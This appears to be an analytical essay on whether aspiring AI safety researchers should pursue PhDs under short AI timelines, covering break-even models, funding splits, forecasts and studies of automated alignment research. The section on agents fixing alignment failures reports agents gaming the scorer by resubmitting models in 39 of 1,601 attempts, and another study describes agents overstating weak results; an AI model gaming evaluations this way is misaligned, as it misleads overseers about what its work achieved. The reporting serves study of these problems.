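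However, Ord relied on surveys in which the median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. By 2022 researchers could already experiment on large language models, so a student who waited from 2022 to 2027 would learn less by waiting than one who waited from 2014 to 2019. The argument from nearsightedness therefore supports training the early fellows more than it supports training the last class.

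Cotton-Barratt took up this argument a year after Ord and was less willing to wait. He argued that only people already working on AI safety could prepare for AI that came early, while many more could work on dangers that came late. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, who typically thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50. But they expected ten times as much work on AI safety if AI came late, and thought current work would be somewhat more relevant if it came soon.

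Multiplying the middle estimates gave extra work aimed at early AI about three times the direct value of work aimed at later AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). When he counted only how much work helped the field grow, work aimed at later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse either conclusion, and he recommended a mixture of efforts for different dates.

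Cotton-Barratt thanked Ord and Daniel Dewey for discussing the subject with him. He called 20 years "soon", and Dewey later used the same window to choose grants.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* also argues for starting research that nobody will have time to finish. People could hand the incomplete research programme to AI systems able to continue it, and would otherwise have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. If so, a student halfway through a good thesis when such AI arrives has not wasted her time. This raises p for a student already working on alignment, but not for one still taking classes.

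### Does personal fit matter more than timelines?

Lawsen thought a student should mostly ask whether a particular PhD suits her, because the differences between PhDs can outweigh any plausible change in her forecast.

Lawsen is right about most changes in forecast. Todd agreed that moving a median from 25 years to 20 would make little difference, and with p at 0 it raises the break-even multiplier only from 1.26 to 1.29. The difference between a supervisor who teaches good judgement and one who rarely meets students is surely bigger than that. But shortening the median from five years to two raises the multiplier from 2.02 to 5.66, and very few supervisors are good enough to make up for that. The title of Lawsen's post is therefore too strong for anyone who thinks AI is likely within a few years.

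He listed some exceptions himself. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, so students' lack of access to the largest models would matter more. A PhD outside alignment also looks worse when time is short, and starting any PhD before checking whether the degree is necessary looks like a mistake.

Ryan Kidd of MATS offered a way to combine fit and timelines. He wrote *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* because newcomers were adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that could pay off quickly, often without enough experience to make much difference. ("Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value.) He suggested four steps:

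1. Write down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write a plan for each date as if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of disaster.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

Suppose someone in 2023 thinks the three dates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that they would produce one unit of output a year in a job, or half a unit a year during a five-year PhD and 1.5 units a year after it.

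| AGI arrives in | Probability | Total from the job | Total from the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 2032 | 30% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2042 | 20% | 19 | 23.5 |

The job is the best plan for 2027, scoring 2.0 (4 × 50%), and for 2032, scoring 2.7. The PhD is the best plan for 2042, scoring 4.7. Following the rule literally would mean choosing the PhD. But the job would be useful whenever AGI arrived, and it produces slightly more in total across the three dates, at 8.5 units against 8.25 for the PhD.

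Kidd's rule goes wrong here because it credits each plan only for the date it was made for. He partly allows for this, since the "~" in his title stands for blending the plans, which he recommends to anyone who dislikes risk. But adding up each plan's results across dates is a good idea even for someone who doesn't mind risk. He also warns against adjusting forecasts to justify a plan one already prefers.

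One reader thought people overestimated how long they would need before they could contribute, since some newcomers had done useful work within their first year, though these generally had a background in AI. The same reader said that being one of 300 researchers seemed more useful than being one of 1,500. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, an additional researcher would be worth five times as much in the smaller field, if total work grew in proportion to the number of researchers. Another reader pointed out that students can also learn from trying out a plan. A few months of alignment research would give a student much better evidence about whether a PhD suits her than the exercise itself could.

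### One student and many grantees

A student has to choose one route at a time, but a funder can pay for several at once. This affects what each should do, even if they have the same forecast and both want to do as much good as possible.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI comes soon, when only people who start work now will help, and a 70% chance that it comes later, when only people with long training will. If returns are logarithmic in both cases, the best split of places matches the probabilities. A funder with 40 places in an empty field would give 12 to people starting work now and 28 to PhD students, because the first few people in either group are worth far more than the last few in the other.

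If the field already had 10 people in the first group and 90 in the second, 32 of the 40 new places should go to people starting work and only eight to PhD students. The funder therefore has to count everyone in the field, not just its own grantees. In practice, people are somewhat useful in both cases, so the exact split matters less.

At the best split, one more person is worth the same in either group, so a student can choose whichever route suits her better, as Lawsen recommended. But if the chance of early AI rises to 50% and the split stays at 42 and 98, one more person starting work is worth 2.3 times as much as one more PhD student. The PhD is then still the better choice for a student who would be more than 2.3 times as good on that route, but fewer people will meet that condition.

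Tristan Cook replied to Lawsen that the best number of PhD students had probably fallen as forecast AI timelines shortened, so people should need a stronger personal fit to do a PhD. Lawsen doubted that a community should start by deciding how many people to send down each route. But a funder can change how many PhDs and short programmes it pays for and let people choose between them.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled a funder unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. Changing the probability of either by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference to how well the funder did. A funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could do 20% to 40% better by correcting it. These results depend on Cook's guesses for the inputs, but they suggest that a funder who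 gives reasonable weight to each forecast doesn't need to adjust those weights every time a forecast moves.

A funder can also save money for later, which a student can't do with her time, but funders can save too much. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

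Funders and researchers may do the most good under different timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers when effort would do most to prevent AI systems from taking control, setting aside how likely each date is. It suggests that researchers and policy experts who can start at once have the most influence if AI automates all AI research towards the early end of a range from two to ten years from now. Funders have more influence if this happens towards the late end, because very large sums are hard to spend well until new organisations and researchers are ready.

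A new graduate fits neither description, since she can't yet do much if AI comes very soon and has no fortune to spend if it comes later. A job with good training, or a PhD in which she starts alignment research early, is better for her than an option that is useful only if AI arrives at one particular time.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 class included both short and long bets, perhaps by accident, since Adam Gleave was in his fifth year and three others had not yet started. Assume a five-year median, no growth, and students who are half as useful as employees until they finish (p = 0.5). A new five-year PhD would then be justified if a trained year were worth about one and a half untrained ones. For a student with one year left, a trained year would need to be worth only about 7% more than an untrained one.

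She would also find out sooner if she had made a mistake. Lawsen noted that it is easier to leave a PhD than to enter one, so a student who comes to expect AGI sooner halfway through can still take a job, unless she changes her forecast only because AGI has already arrived, when it is too late to switch.

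## Will there be research left for people who finish training around 2030?

A student who began an American PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031 if she takes five years, or in the middle of 2032 at the median pace. After another three to five years as a research contributor, she would become a research lead between 2034 and 2037. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while she is in her second year. The median expert on a large forecasting panel doesn't expect AI to outperform most skilled professionals until 2050. The 2028 and 2050 dates are for different milestones, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

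### What each forecast is about

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So OpenAI could announce its 2028 researcher on time and still need many people.

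How many people are needed will depend on what the system can do. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) says it could also set its own research questions, which is the part of the job our student is training for. The date is a company target, not a forecast, and OpenAI says it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when companies will reach a narrower milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline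 Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier and added a simple method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo thinks they now work about twice as fast with AI, so AI adds 1 to their normal speed of 1. He expects the added amount to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20, or an added 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which points to around the middle of 2028. If the speed-up today is only 1.04, roughly his lower limit, the same calculation gives 44 months, or a date around 2030. Both dates come before the student graduates. But some of the evidence for such fast growth comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who Kokotajlo thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

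Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project now makes all its forecasts conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow them down would expect later dates.

Automating all the coding also falls well short of automating the research. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder a little sooner than Lifland did, but AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work a little later. The length of the gap between the two matters a great deal to someone who will graduate during it.

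The 2050 date comes from an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale to the public and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost at most five times as much as the professional. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

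Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. On that view, the student would probably have at least seven years of work after her PhD. But AI could take over most alignment research long before it outperformed lawyers and accountants, so 2050 is a poor estimate of when her job would disappear.

The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best model would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, which measures this, reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had moved their dates for AGI earlier in recent years, but it judged none especially reliable.

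### AI agents that fixed alignment failures

Direct tests of AI doing research are more useful here than forecasts. The most relevant test is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, they gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a small open model to retrain.

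Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. They started with a survey of earlier research. Each agent then proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

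(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would therefore score 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. One of the tests they used to check for this damage was the 57-subject test that Dan Hendrycks and Collin Burns had helped to create.

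The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the failures. These contributors had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

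Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was probably luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every test without damaging the model's general abilities. This is weak evidence of the people's ability, since many good ideas in machine learning fail until someone has adjusted them. A fairer test would let people see their scores and revise their ideas for the same 48 hours.

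Excluding the computing for training, each agent still cost far less per hour than a person, at roughly $4 compared with the $150 the researchers paid people. An idea that took a person eight hours cost $1,200, while a team of five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130.

Another result is worse news for the student. Thirty new runs that started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so even those choosing their own direction had human ideas to draw on. But on these problems, the researchers detected no benefit from having an experienced person choose the starting point.

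However, these problems could be scored because somebody had already decided what deception looks like in a test and how to count it. The paper contrasts them with alignment problems where people cannot easily tell whether an answer is right, such as finding out what a model really knows, which Burns worked on during his PhD. An automated researcher's mistakes on those problems might go unnoticed. Agents also need watching on problems that can be scored, since the researchers caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

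### The same model on questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

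The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed much the same directions as the authors had. Then they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

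Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since. Still, one model did well in one study and badly in the other, which suggests that having a clear score explains much of the difference. Without a clear score, the agents could not tell a good answer from a poor one or know when to start again. Adam Gleave thinks students learn these skills during a PhD by bringing ideas to a good supervisor every week.

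### What is changing inside OpenAI

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November 2026 in a second report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may have come from changes in which tasks staff gave the agents, rather than from better models.

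OpenAI's agents did best at jobs that a junior researcher might expect to start with. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Some OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them.

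People still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside the November report, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Safety researchers still credited people with every idea. But the researchers were judging the importance of their own contributions, and one had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

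### If junior work disappears first

On a pessimistic view, the student will arrive too late. Contributors do much of the work that agents are learning fastest, and she was going to spend three to five years as one. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. If managers hire accordingly, there may be few jobs for new PhDs, even if experienced leads are still in demand.

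This would also remove the step where new leads get their practice. Universities might then be among the few places still willing to pay a beginner to learn. But professors fund students partly because they need people to run experiments, so some may prefer agents too.

She may also have far less AI to work with than her competitors. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at customer prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The $10,000 research allowance in the old Open Philanthropy fellowship would have lasted about four days. Cheaper models will help her, but also people at companies.

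### If judgement becomes the scarce skill

In the optimistic view, deep training will become more valuable, because faster engineering leaves researchers spending most of their time on what agents do badly. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent building and running experiments and 20 spent choosing the question and judging the results. Suppose a PhD makes someone twice as fast at the second part and no faster at the first.

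| What agents can do | Days without a PhD | Days with a PhD | Advantage from the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Make experiments ten times faster | 28 | 18 | 1.56 |
| Do all the experiments instantly | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Also judge as fast and as well as a trained person | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

An advantage of 1.11 would not make up for a five-year PhD in which the student did nothing useful, even if transformative AI never came. An advantage of 1.56 would make up for it if there were an even chance of such AI within ten years. These numbers are invented and matter less than the pattern, which is that automation makes training more valuable until AI catches up in judgement as well, and then the advantage disappears.

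There is already some evidence that AI is catching up. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Those tests used questions with checkable answers, so they have the same limitation as the study of alignment failures. If the result also held for open-ended research, the optimistic case would become doubtful before the student graduated.

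More valuable skills don't guarantee more jobs, either. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi that partial automation often raises employment, citing American radiologists, who are well paid and more numerous than before. They spend about a third of their time analysing images, so AI makes them perhaps 20% or 30% more productive. But in the example above, agents that made experiments ten times faster would let a researcher without a PhD finish 3.6 times as many projects. Demand for alignment research would have to grow 3.6-fold to keep everyone employed.

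There might be research left for them, at least for a while. The time that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, even as agents took over more of the work. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from existing staff who moved from other subjects. The staff who moved could supervise students or compete with them.

### What a slowdown would change

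A slowdown in AI progress would give a PhD student more time to use her training. If AI able to replace research leads were certain to arrive seven years after she started a five-year PhD, she would have two years left to work after finishing. If she did nothing useful during the degree, each of those two years would have to be worth 3.5 years of an untrained person's work for the PhD to break even. With a three-year delay, she would have five years left, and each would have to be worth only 2.

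How much time she gained would depend heavily on when the slowdown began. Suppose that, at full speed, this kind of AI would arrive in autumn 2032, just after she finished at the median pace. If progress had dropped to half speed when she started in 2026, the AI would arrive in 2038. If it dropped to half speed in autumn 2029, she would have until 2035, and if it dropped in autumn 2031, she would have only until 2033.

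A slowdown probably wouldn't bring back the junior jobs, since companies could keep using the agents they already had. It would extend the period when agents do most of the engineering but people still have to judge the results, which is when a PhD is most useful.

Governments have not agreed on a pause. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold talks by November. When President Trump and President Xi met in China that month, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The agreement was not in any written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi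 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump opposes international rules that would hold the technology back, though at least one member of Congress has called for an urgent pause.

A partial slowdown may also achieve less than people expect. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for Astra in the training and experiments OpenAI tracked fell by 59%, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Limits on one company or one type of model could have a similar result, so the student would gain much more from an agreement that covered total computing power.

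### Which evidence would favour which view

The best first step would be a larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If newer agents wrote papers that the original authors would accept, there would be less reason to expect a long period in which human judgement is scarce. If the agents' engineering kept improving but the authors still rejected the papers for the same reasons, deep training would look more valuable. OpenAI's safety researchers could also report, for each new model, whether people still came up with all the main ideas.

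Job figures would test the pessimistic view more directly. If alignment teams kept growing while new PhD graduates and MATS alumni took longer to find work, agents would probably be replacing beginners. If those teams hired more beginners to direct agents, the student would have less to worry about. Employers would have to publish separate figures for junior and senior jobs, because total staff could rise while junior hiring fell.

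Neither kind of evidence would show whether a PhD teaches the judgement that agents lack. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents and the same unpublished questions to people with a PhD and to people who had spent those years in a job. The original authors would grade the papers without knowing who had directed the agents. Sixty attempts at $3,000 each would cost $180,000 in AI use, less than Open Philanthropy spent on the average fellow, although computing and the reviewers' time would cost extra. If this began soon, the student could have the results by spring 2028, when she would have finished most of her classes and could still leave for a job.
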